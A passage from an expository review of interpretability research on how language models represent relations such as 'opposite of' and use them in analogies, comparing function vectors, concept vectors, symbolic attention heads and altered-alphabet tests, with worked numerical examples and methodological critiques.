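3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by $\bar{a}_j$, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, choose the heads with the largest rises, and add up their average outputs for the relation.

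In symbols, the effect of head $j$ on one prompt and the resulting function vector are

$$E_j = P(\text{dirty} \mid a_j := \bar{a}_j) - P(\text{dirty}), \qquad v = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_j$$

If the model gives "dirty" a probability of 4% on the shuffled prompt, and replacing one head's output raises this to 19%, the head has an effect of 15 percentage points on that prompt.

Todd and colleagues built the vector for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from only 10 of its 448 heads. They added it to the residual stream in two kinds of prompt: one with shuffled examples and one with just the word. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities. They counted only words that the model had answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

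| Added to GPT-J | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| the average activation of the whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence said that a word "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J completed it with the word's opposite 2.4% of the time by default and 52.7% of the time with the vector. Across 20 other prompt layouts, with different prefixes and separators, adding function vectors raised accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%.

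A later paper, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), studies how the examples combine to form the vector. It reports that these heads attend more to examples that leave no doubt about the task. In a prompt about the past tense, for instance, "run → ran" would be more informative than "put → put".

Many researchers came to treat function vectors as the model's concept of a task. A vector that works in 20 layouts must carry some information about the relation, but it might still depend on the format of the examples used to extract it.

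### Scoring heads by similarity

Opiełka and colleagues tested this in 2026 with seven relations: opposite, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. For each relation, they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French) and multiple-choice questions in English. A multiple-choice prompt for "opposite" might list "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal" as possible partners for "unveil", with the letter (d) as the correct answer. They gave all 1,050 prompts to two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

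They ranked attention heads by causal effect using the measure that Todd and colleagues had defined, averaged over all the formats. They ranked the heads by consistency using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find which prompts produce similar outputs from a head, without using the answer.

A small example with invented similarities shows how the score works. Take four prompts: opposites and plurals, each as an open-ended and as a multiple-choice question. They form six pairs. The target for a pair is 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 if they don't. For each head, we compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on the two prompts in each pair:

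| Pair of prompts | Target | Head that groups by relation | Head that groups by format |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite (open), opposite (choice) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| plural (open), plural (choice) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| opposite (open), plural (open) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| opposite (choice), plural (choice) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| opposite (open), plural (choice) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| opposite (choice), plural (open) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
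| **Score** | | **1** | **−0.5** |

The score is Spearman's rank correlation between a head's column and the target. This measure replaces each number with its rank from 1 to 6, and tied numbers share the average of their ranks. In the target column, the two 1s get rank 5.5 and the four 0s get 2.5. The average rank is 3.5, so the deviations from it are +2, +2, −1, −1, −1 and −1. For the head that groups by format, they are −1, −1, +2, +2, −1 and −1. Multiplying the two columns' deviations row by row and adding the products gives −6. Dividing this by 12, the sum of the squared deviations in either column, gives a score of −0.5. The head that groups by relation has the same ranks as the target, so it scores 1.

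A head can represent the relation and still get a low score. Suppose its similarity is 0.6 for pairs with the same relation, 0.8 for pairs with the same format and 0.1 for the other two pairs. Its score is 0, although its outputs clearly reflect the relation. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.8, the score rises to 0.87. The method therefore finds heads that reflect the relation more strongly than the format, and misses heads that reflect it more weakly.

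A fairly high score isn't enough to show that a head represents a relation across formats. In the full set of 1,050 prompts, about a third of the pairs with the same relation also have the same format. A head that represented the same relation entirely separately in each format could therefore score about 0.54, so researchers should also directly measure the similarity between prompts that share a relation but differ in format.

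### Two different sets of heads

The two rankings had no heads in common among the top five, and few among the top 20. The table shows how many they shared, along with the number we would expect if both had picked 100 heads at random:

| Model | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 100 | Expected by chance among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
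| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The rankings are somewhat related, since their top 100 heads overlap at least about three times as much as chance predicts. But very few heads have a measurable causal effect, and most of these are not the ones that represent the relation most consistently.

Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the top heads in the similarity ranking and call the result a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation, while function vectors grouped them mainly by format. Function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors also retain some information about format.

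Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors still grouped by format when multiple-choice prompts required the chosen word instead of its letter. The difference between formats is therefore not due only to the letter answers.

Function vectors for the same relation are nearly perpendicular across question types, but they may still share a small component. Suppose one vector is (1, 5, 0) and the other is (1, 0, 5), where the first number is the amount of "opposite of" and the other two represent the question types. Both vectors contain the same amount of "opposite of", but their cosine similarity is 1/26, or about 0.04, because the components for question type are much larger and don't overlap.

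Another of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B suggests that such a component exists. They took head outputs from prompts in one format and put them into scrambled prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open-ended English question by 23 percentage points on average for the most effective head, and outputs from open-ended French prompts raised it by 41 points. The transfer hardly worked in the other direction. Outputs from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question by at most 2 points. None of the five most effective heads in any of these tests was among the five that make up the concept vector.

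Opiełka and colleagues looked for a shared component by keeping only the three heads that mattered in all three formats. The outputs of these heads were still nearly perpendicular across formats, and they concluded that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". A better test would be to average the function vectors of all seven relations within each format and subtract that average before comparing, which would remove the 5s in the invented example.

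Heads can also be chosen without scrambled prompts or a comparison of formats. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their expected output on general text.

### What follows "salty"

To compare how the two kinds of vector steer a model, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with two competing relations. A prompt might give three pairs of English opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and then the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with the more recent relation. It gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet".

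They then added a vector for "opposite of" from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

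The tokens "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore carried the relation, but it also carried the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts carried mainly the format, in which an answer begins with a bracket. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely in all three cases.

This example is only one word, but the results for 100 prompts per relation went in the same direction. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when their format matched the prompt's, and often lost it when the format differed. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on where the vectors came from.

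The steering strength may exaggerate the difference. For this model, the researchers multiplied each vector by 10, which also amplified any information about brackets in it. That might explain why the enlarged function vector produced a bracket, while a head's output from a multiple-choice prompt could help with an open-ended question when they transplanted it at its normal size.

### Whether the abstract representation drives the answer

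A model's most abstract representation of a relation is not necessarily the one that produces its answers. A model might complete "clean →" mainly through attention heads tied to the format of the examples, while other heads represent "opposite of" in much the same way in every format. A researcher who found only the second set would have good evidence that the model has the concept, but could easily be wrong to assume that the model uses it to complete the analogy. Anthropic's suggestion about inner conflict rests on a similar assumption.

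Concept vectors have some influence, as "sweet" shows, but they seem to need a prompt that already contains the relation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), tested this by giving two Llama 3.1 models a word and no examples. The 8B model answered correctly about 50% of the time with function vectors and 14% with concept vectors. For the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 2%. A concept vector can apparently strengthen a relation that competes with another, but rarely introduce a new one.

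Concept vectors can also work across languages. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. Vectors taken from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* ("dead") after *vivo* ("alive"). This resembles a result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where synonym features from an English prompt produced synonyms in French and Chinese.

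The two sets of results seem to disagree about function vectors. Lindsey and colleagues liken their antonym features to function vectors, and these features were shared between languages and could change the answer. In the 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors grouped by relation across languages when questions were open-ended, but that this grouping broke down for multiple choice. The results may differ partly because Lindsey and colleagues changed only the language, not the question format. Nobody has tested whether Haiku's antonym features are active in multiple-choice questions.

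The two teams also examined different things, one the outputs of attention heads and the other individual features. A head's output can contain several features at once, so a function vector from French prompts may combine a feature for "opposite of" with another for French. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder to separate these features, so they could replace one and keep the other. A feature could therefore be abstract and affect the answer even if it makes up only a small part of the output of the heads that carry it.

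The ranking by causal effect can also miss heads that matter, because it replaces one head at a time. If a relation depends on several heads together, restoring any one of them may have little effect. Removing all the concept-vector heads at once while the model processes an ordinary prompt would test more directly whether the model depends on them. If accuracy stayed the same, the heads might still serve as a backup, which is one of two explanations that Opiełka and colleagues consider.

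### Features that detect a relation and features that apply it

Their other explanation is that some heads detect the relation and others carry it out. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar among the features of Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model.

They began with task vectors, a close relative of function vectors. To make one, they averaged the residual stream at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small". Running this average through a sparse autoencoder gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task, probably because an average over many prompts is unlike the single activations on which the autoencoder was trained. So they adjusted the weights $\theta_i$ of the features directly, to minimize

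$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P\Big(\text{right answer} \;\Big|\; \text{steering with } \sum_i \theta_i d_i\Big) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The first term rewards a combination of features that makes the model perform the task without examples. The second removes features that don't help enough to justify their weight. This cut the number of active features by about 70% and kept the vector's effect on the task.

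Many of the remaining features had a clear meaning. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features, because they are active just before the model has to carry out the task. On average, 89.8% of their activation in the example prompts fell on the arrows. In ordinary text, the feature for antonyms was active on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", before the antonym appeared.

That is some evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the arrow format. But several of the phrases that activated it most contained "both" or "between", which often come before a contrast, so the feature might respond to these words. This needs a control, such as checking that the feature is inactive on "and" in "both bread and butter". Steering gives the name some support, since most of the execution features improved only one task. The exceptions improved closely related tasks, such as translation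 from different languages.

The researchers then traced which earlier features led to these and found a second type, which they call task-detection features. 96.8% of these features' activation fell on tokens that complete an example, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". Removing the detection features while keeping the heads' attention fixed made the matching execution features much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, one of which was matching people to their professions.

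A model can use different features to recognise a relation in one place and apply it in another. Concept vectors correspond only loosely to detection features, as do function vectors to execution features. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not compare open-ended with multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show that detection features are more abstract than execution features. Detection features are also active on the examples, whereas Opiełka and colleagues measured both kinds of vector at the last token of the prompt.

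In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues compared 168 open-ended prompts that the model had answered correctly with 132 that it had got wrong. The concept vectors often grouped with the right relation in both cases. When it answered wrongly, the model seems to have represented the right relation but then failed to produce the right word, or produced a reasonable one that didn't match the expected answer.

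### Relations without a stable vector: "previous" and "next"

In the same paper, Opiełka and colleagues failed to find concept vectors for two relations, "next" and "previous". "Next" links Monday to Tuesday, "a" to "b" and "seven" to "eight", and "previous" links them in reverse. They also tested both relations in meaningless rows of letters or words, where the model had to pick the item just before or after a star, ignoring any dots.

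The best attention head in the Llama models had a similarity score of 0.75 for relations such as "opposite of" and "category of", but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The vectors grouped the prompts by the kind of list, or by whether the items were words or letters. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about the rows with a star.

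The researchers suspect that the model generalizes badly because it uses different methods for different lists. To test this, they gave it puzzles in which "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to change "ghi" in the same way. They used only 20 prompts per alphabet, and the model solved seven (35%) with the normal alphabet, two (10%) with a slightly rearranged one, and none with a heavily rearranged one. Rearranging the alphabet also makes the puzzles harder because the model has to look up each letter's place in an unfamiliar order.

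A model may have less of a shared representation for "next" than for "opposite of". English uses "next" for both the day after Monday and the letter to the right of a star, but the first depends on a memorised order and the second on position in the prompt. A model could reasonably represent them as two relations.

The method would also miss a relation that the model represents nonlinearly, as Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge. If a model arranged the months in a circle, as some models do the weekdays, "next" would mean turning by 30° for months but about 51° for weekdays. The two operations might have little in common as vectors, even though both advance a list by one. To look for a shared operation, researchers could take the heads' outputs from prompts about weekdays and insert them into scrambled prompts about months. If this made the model more likely to follow "March" with "April",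 the model would have some common means of moving to the next item, even though its vectors for the two lists look different.

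## How to tell whether a model uses relations to draw analogies

A model can represent the relation "author of" and still fail to complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" with George Orwell. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied where such attempts go wrong. They gave this and other proportional analogies to three open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and compared what happened inside the models when the answer was right and when it was wrong.

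### Ruling out shortcuts and missing knowledge

A wrong answer isn't evidence of a failed analogy if the model lacks a fact it needs, such as who wrote *1984*. Lee, Song and colleagues therefore had each model complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", and dropped the analogy if the model lacked either fact. A model can also answer correctly without using the relation, because it might output "George Orwell" after any mention of *1984*. So they tried the prompt without Jane Austen, and then just "1984 is to", and dropped the analogy if the model still got it right. This removes many questions that a model could answer by picking a word close to the third word in the analogy, the weakness that Linzen found in tests of word vectors.

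The models answered between 43% and 57% of the remaining analogies correctly, although they could recall the facts involved. The researchers took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model.

A model could still get this question right without using the relation "author of". It could infer from "Jane Austen" that the answer is a person, then pick the person most associated with *1984*, Orwell. A stricter test would keep the third term and change the relation, so that "Persuasion is to Anne Elliot as 1984 is to" requires the main character, Winston Smith.

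### Following the relation through the prompt

The model produces its answer at the last token, "to", where attention heads can draw on everything earlier in the prompt. Lee, Song and colleagues blocked attention from this token to one earlier position at a time, across a fifth of the layers at once. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers noticeably lowered accuracy. The layers that mattered for "Jane Austen" were slightly earlier than those for "1984".

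We would expect this from a model that processes text from left to right. The text up to "Persuasion" doesn't yet show which relation the prompt is about, so the model has to combine the first two terms at "Jane Austen" or later.

The researchers used Patchscopes to find out what the activations at these positions contain. This method copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. Their second prompt listed pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ended with "Persuasion is to x". They replaced the activation at "x" with the one recorded at "Jane Austen" and checked whether the model continued with "author of". They used a different prompt to test whether the activation still identified Austen.

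The activations identified the people and books about equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly, but the relation was much harder to recover when the answer was wrong. Because the second prompt names *Persuasion*, a model could work out "author of" from that title and an activation that identified only Austen. But if that were the whole explanation, the relation should have been about as easy to recover when the answer was wrong.

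The researchers tried to correct wrong answers in two further experiments. In the first, they replaced the opening pair with one that had worked in another analogy with the same relation. In the second, they took the analogies that the model still got wrong and copied the activation at the second term ("Jane Austen") into the position of "as".

| Model | Fixed by a first pair that had worked | Of the rest, fixed by copying into "as" | Fixed in total |
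|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |

Lee, Song and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty both extracting the relation from the first pair and applying it to the second. They contrast this with earlier findings that people mostly struggle with the first step and find the second fairly easy.

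Both sets of figures are probably somewhat too high. Any new opening pair might fix some errors by chance, so the first experiment needs a comparison with pairs that had failed elsewhere. In the second, the researchers tried every combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into, and reported the best one. The best of hundreds of combinations will look better than it would on new questions. A useful control would copy in the second term of a pair with a different relation, which should not help.

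### Matching the parts of two stories

In a story analogy, the model has to work out which parts correspond, whereas a proportional analogy gives it the pairs. Lee, Song and colleagues used 360 questions, each with a source story, an analogous story that had few words in common with it, and a distractor that shared many of its nouns. The model had to choose the analogous story, and an answer counted only if the model gave it with the options in both orders. The three models got between 42% and 61% of the questions right.

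The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads to distinguish a source story paired with its analogue from the same story paired with its distractor. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5 14B, the classifiers averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

These layers may not represent analogy, because the two kinds of pair also differ in their wording. Every distractor shares nouns with the source, and the analogues mostly don't. A classifier could therefore do well just by labelling pairs with repeated nouns "not analogous". The original questions also included two random stories, which the researchers discarded. These would have made a good control because they share neither words nor structure with the source, so a classifier that only detects repeated nouns would label them analogous.

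Results from smaller models are much less encouraging. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used 872 short narratives that illustrate proverbs, taken from an existing dataset. One is about an entrepreneur who says that the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace, and its analogue is about a young presenter who grows stronger with each setback. For each story, a classifier had to rank other stories, with those that shared its proverb first. The researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the analogous stories rank above all the rest.

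The best classifier using activations from Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.35, while ranking the stories by cosine similarity scored 0.32. Two of these models also scored 0.35 when asked directly, and they preferred an analogous story to another one only 45–49% of the time, no better than guessing. If the sets of candidate stories were comparable, a score of 0.35 means that the classifiers found almost nothing useful in the activations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82 when asked in the same way, so the task is not impossible.

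The difference from the 82.9% result may come from whether the models processed the stories separately or together. McGovern and colleagues computed activations for each story separately and compared them afterwards. Lee, Song and colleagues gave the model both stories together, so its attention heads could compare them. If analogy depends on that comparison, stories with the same structure need not have similar activations when the model processes them one at a time. That would be evidence against the idea that a model retrieves analogous cases because their activations are similar, at least for small models and whole stories.

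McGovern and colleagues also found a clear example of a classifier that succeeds for the wrong reason. In a second task, they looked for phrases with parallel wording in Augustine's sermons. The classifier scored 0.93 using activations, but the distance between the two phrases in the text alone gave a score of 0.98.

### The mutual alignment score

A classifier can at best detect that two stories are analogous. To look for the pairing of parts, Lee, Song and colleagues defined a mutual alignment score. They took the activation at every token in both stories and calculated all the cosine similarities between them. Two tokens form a match if each is the other's most similar token:

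$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the two stories. Suppose one story describes water that runs through pipes into a house, and the other describes air that passes down the throat into the lungs. With three words from each and invented similarities, we might have:

| | air | throat | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
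| **pipes** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **house** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's best match, at 0.7, so they form a pair. "Pipes" and "throat" are also each other's best match. "House" is most similar to "air", but "air" is more similar to "water", so "house" has no partner and the score is 2/3.

When the models chose the right story, the source scored higher with its analogue than with the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. When they chose the wrong story, the distractor scored higher in most layers. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

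This result partly answers the objection that closeness can't be used to match the parts of an analogy. The distance between two features is fixed, but a token's activation changes with its context. The activation at "air" may encode that air is what flows, which could bring it close to the activation at "water" in a story about pipes.

The score doesn't measure whether the pairs are right. If we swapped the labels "throat" and "lungs" in the table, "pipes" would pair with "lungs" and the score would still be 2/3. Commas and common words can form pairs too. Researchers could compare the pairs with ones made by people, and test whether the model uses the pairs the method found. For example, they could swap the activations at "throat" and "lungs" and see whether the model's account of the analogy changes.

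### Analogy as an added vector

With natural text, it is hard to be sure what a model has already learned. Minegishi and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial world with two groups of entities. Every relation between two entities in the first group also held between their counterparts in the second, much as the solar system and the atom share a structure in Gentner's example. The training data contained three kinds of fact:

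- single facts, such as "entity 1 has relation 57 to entity 2"
- chains of two facts, like "the mother of Bob's father"
- counterparts, such as "entity 1 corresponds to entity 11", with a special token $f$ for "corresponds to"

The training data left out some chains and some counterparts. To predict a missing counterpart, the model has to find the entity in the second group that has the same relations to its neighbours.

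A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned in three stages. It first memorised the training facts, then completed new chains, and finally predicted new counterparts. Predicting counterparts was much more fragile than completing chains. This ability never appeared with only 100 relations, probably because too many entities then had similar roles. With 1,000 relations, the model acquired it and later lost it. It also failed to appear when too many of the single facts were removed, and wider models did not reliably do better. The default setting has ten pairs of counterparts and leaves out a tenth of them, so each run tests only one pair, though some experiments varied the number of entities.

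The trained model's method is simple. Its attention head copies information about the source entity to the position of $f$, where the model adds it to the vector for $f$:

$$\text{target} \approx \text{source} + f$$

If the source is the sun, the sum lands near the nucleus, and if the source is a planet, the same step lands near the electron. This is the parallelogram from word vectors, except that the step leads from one domain to the other. It works only if the two groups have the same arrangement, so that a single step fits every pair. (The researchers call $f$ a functor, after the term in mathematics for a mapping between two systems that preserves their structure.)

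They measured how close counterparts were with Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise, so the energy adds up the squared distances between counterparts. During training, the energy fell substantially before the model could predict new counterparts. The cosine similarity between $f$ and the step from source to target rose at the same time as the model's accuracy.

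Both measurements are necessary because low energy means only that counterparts are close. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), the nucleus at (0, 1), the planet at (2, 0) and the electron at (2, 1). If we count each pair once, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, and adding $f$ = (0, 1) to each source gives its target. If we move the electron to (2, −1), the energy is still 2, but we now have to add (0, −1) to the planet to reach the electron, so no single $f$ maps both sources to their targets.

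Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2, using a puzzle that the model had to solve from the prompt. Item 1 has relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 has relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. If item 1 corresponds to item 6, what corresponds to item 3? Gemma 2 2B gave the right answer, item 7, a probability of 74%. In the later layers of the 2B and 9B models, the energy between counterparts fell as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed the same pattern, and so did Gemma 2 9B on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

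A model could solve the puzzle in a simpler way, by matching items by their position in the list. In every version that the paper prints, the item in question comes last in the first group and the answer comes last in the second. Changing the notation also lowered the probability of the right answer, to 27% with different symbols for the relations and to 9% with bare numbers.

The researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence about mechanisms is correlational, and that they have not yet altered the activations to see whether the answers change. For Gemma, the evidence is more about how close the activations are than about the added vector. Activations could also move closer together in later layers for reasons unrelated to analogy, so it would help to know whether the distance between mismatched items, such as the sun and the electron, falls less than the distance between matched items.

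### How closeness can arise, and what it transfers

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies a looser kind of analogy, in which a model learns that two things share one property and infers that they share another. For example, a model that learns that chairs and sofas are used for resting, and that sofas are furniture, might conclude that chairs are furniture too.

A very simple transformer provably carries a fact about sofas over to chairs if it learns that fact together with what sofas and chairs are each used for. Because the answer about use is the same for both, training gives them nearly the same internal vector. Whatever the model then learns about sofas also applies to chairs.

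When the model learns the facts in two stages, their order affects whether it infers that chairs are furniture. It succeeds if it first learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and then that sofas are furniture. It fails if it first learns that chairs are used for resting and sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are also used for resting. By then it has given the two words nearly perpendicular vectors, and it can learn the last fact without moving those vectors closer together.

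The proof makes this failure rather easy to get, because it allows only the final layer to change in the second stage. The experiments are more persuasive, since in GPT-2 the researchers trained all the layers throughout. The table gives the percentage of new cases in which the model made the inference:

| Model | All facts together | Shared use first, category last | Second shared use last |
|---|---|---|---|
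| GPT-2, artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The last three models had already learned a lot about furniture from ordinary text, which may be why they still sometimes succeeded after training in the wrong order. The vectors for the two things were also least similar in the last column. But for Qwen-3-8B, this was clear only after Xu and colleagues compared only the strongest fifth of certain activations, so the effect of training order on that model is better established than the explanation.

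Here closeness helps a model extend what it knows, and something similar could happen near the inner conflict feature. If breakups and divided loyalties have similar activations, a model that learns that people feel guilty after a breakup might also expect a soldier who changes sides to feel guilty.

That would be a useful inference, but it transfers a property without matching any parts. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers proportional analogies, if one treats each pair as a single object, but their experiments use single objects such as chairs. They also count an inference as a success whether or not it is true, so a model that placed bats near birds because both fly might conclude that bats lay eggs and still be counted as successful.

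### Turning words into roles

In a rival account, the model replaces the words in a pattern with abstract roles, works out which role comes next, and then looks up the word that fills it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began with a task in which the model sees two examples of a pattern made from random tokens and has to complete a third, so it has little besides the pattern to rely on. With ordinary words, a prompt using the pattern ABA might be "cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, fish moon", to which the answer is "fish". If the examples followed the other pattern, ABB, the answer would be "moon". Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of such prompts right.

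They propose that three kinds of attention head do the work:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example. At the second "cup", they find the first "cup" and pass on its position but not its identity. The result stands for "same as the first item".
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at how the earlier examples ended and predict that the same role comes next.
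3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "fish".

To test whether an attention head's output carries a word or the word's role, researchers designed pairs of prompts in which the word stays the same but its role changes. For example, "cup tree cup … fish moon" follows the pattern ABA, and "tree cup cup … moon fish" follows ABB. In both, the completed example ends in "cup" and the right answer is "fish". The researchers then copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the output carried the word "cup" or "fish", the model should still answer "fish". If it carried the role "same as the second item", the model should now answer "moon", the second item in the first prompt's unfinished example.

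They measured the effect by how far the gap between the two answers' logits moved:

$$s = (z_{\text{moon}} - z_{\text{fish}})_{\text{after}} - (z_{\text{moon}} - z_{\text{fish}})_{\text{before}}$$

If "fish" leads by 4 before the change and by 1 after it, then $s = -1 - (-4) = 3$. Copying roles had an effect in the early layers at the end of each example, and in the middle layers at the last token. A second pair of prompts, with the same pattern but with "fish" and "moon" swapped, showed that the words themselves had an effect in the later layers. The account predicts these effects in these places.

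In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind, one kind at a time. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as they removed more of them. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the added vector in Gemma, because it includes interventions that changed the answer in a predicted way.

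The outputs of the first two kinds of head were most similar when the role was the same, but they also retained some information about the word, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

The symbolic induction heads seem to be largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors depend on the prompt's format, so the predicted role may depend on it too. Copying the predicted role from a list of examples into a multiple-choice question would test this.

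The extended version of the paper covers 13 models and adds letter-string puzzles and verbal analogies. Yang and colleagues found robust evidence for the three kinds of head in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and less clear evidence in GPT-2. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* shows that the heads already work when the model has seen too few examples to be accurate. The contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Copying activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with only one raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

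However, a model may solve the same task differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on only the ABA and ABB patterns. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but did not use the other two kinds of head. They stored the first and second items of the unfinished example in separate sets of directions, then rotated these according to the rule so that the correct item ended up where the later layers read the answer.

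Whether a model learned roles depended on its training data. Li and Webb swapped the average activation for one role with that for the other and counted how often the model changed its answer to match. This never happened with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, happened 5% of the time with 100, and happened almost every time with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary from 5% to 95%.

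The models with smaller vocabularies had still reached 95% accuracy when the researchers measured this. A model trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each always in the same role, did well when the test kept those roles but failed when the researchers reversed them. A model can therefore be highly accurate on familiar material without using roles.

A model may use both the added vector and the symbolic heads. An added vector suits knowledge stored in the model's weights, where every source has a fixed counterpart, while symbolic heads, which look up a role, suit patterns that exist only in the prompt. But "same as the first item" is about as simple as a role can be. An analogy between a breakup and a civil war would require roles such as "what the person is leaving", and the experiments with random tokens don't show that a model assigns those.

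### Altered alphabets

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles such as changing "abc" to "abd". Critics replied that the model had seen the alphabet and similar puzzles many times. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people on modified puzzles that were less likely to appear in the training data, such as ones with larger gaps between the letters.

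In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell altered the alphabet by moving between 2 and 20 letters to new places or replacing letters with symbols. They included questions to check that the model understood the new order. With the altered alphabets, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less accurate than with the normal one, while people did about as well with both. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to draw analogies was less general than people's.

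In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that models can also solve the altered puzzles when allowed to run code for steps such as counting. Allowing code is reasonable in principle, because an unfamiliar alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. But a model with a code tool is a different system from the one the critics tested.

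More recent models have largely overtaken this dispute. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five on a scrambled alphabet. If the new order starts m, q, a, t, z, then the change from "m q a" to "m q t" replaces the last letter with its successor. There were six kinds of change, such as sorting the letters or removing a repeated one. Each model got 600 puzzles with neighbouring letters and 600 with letters two places apart:

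| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
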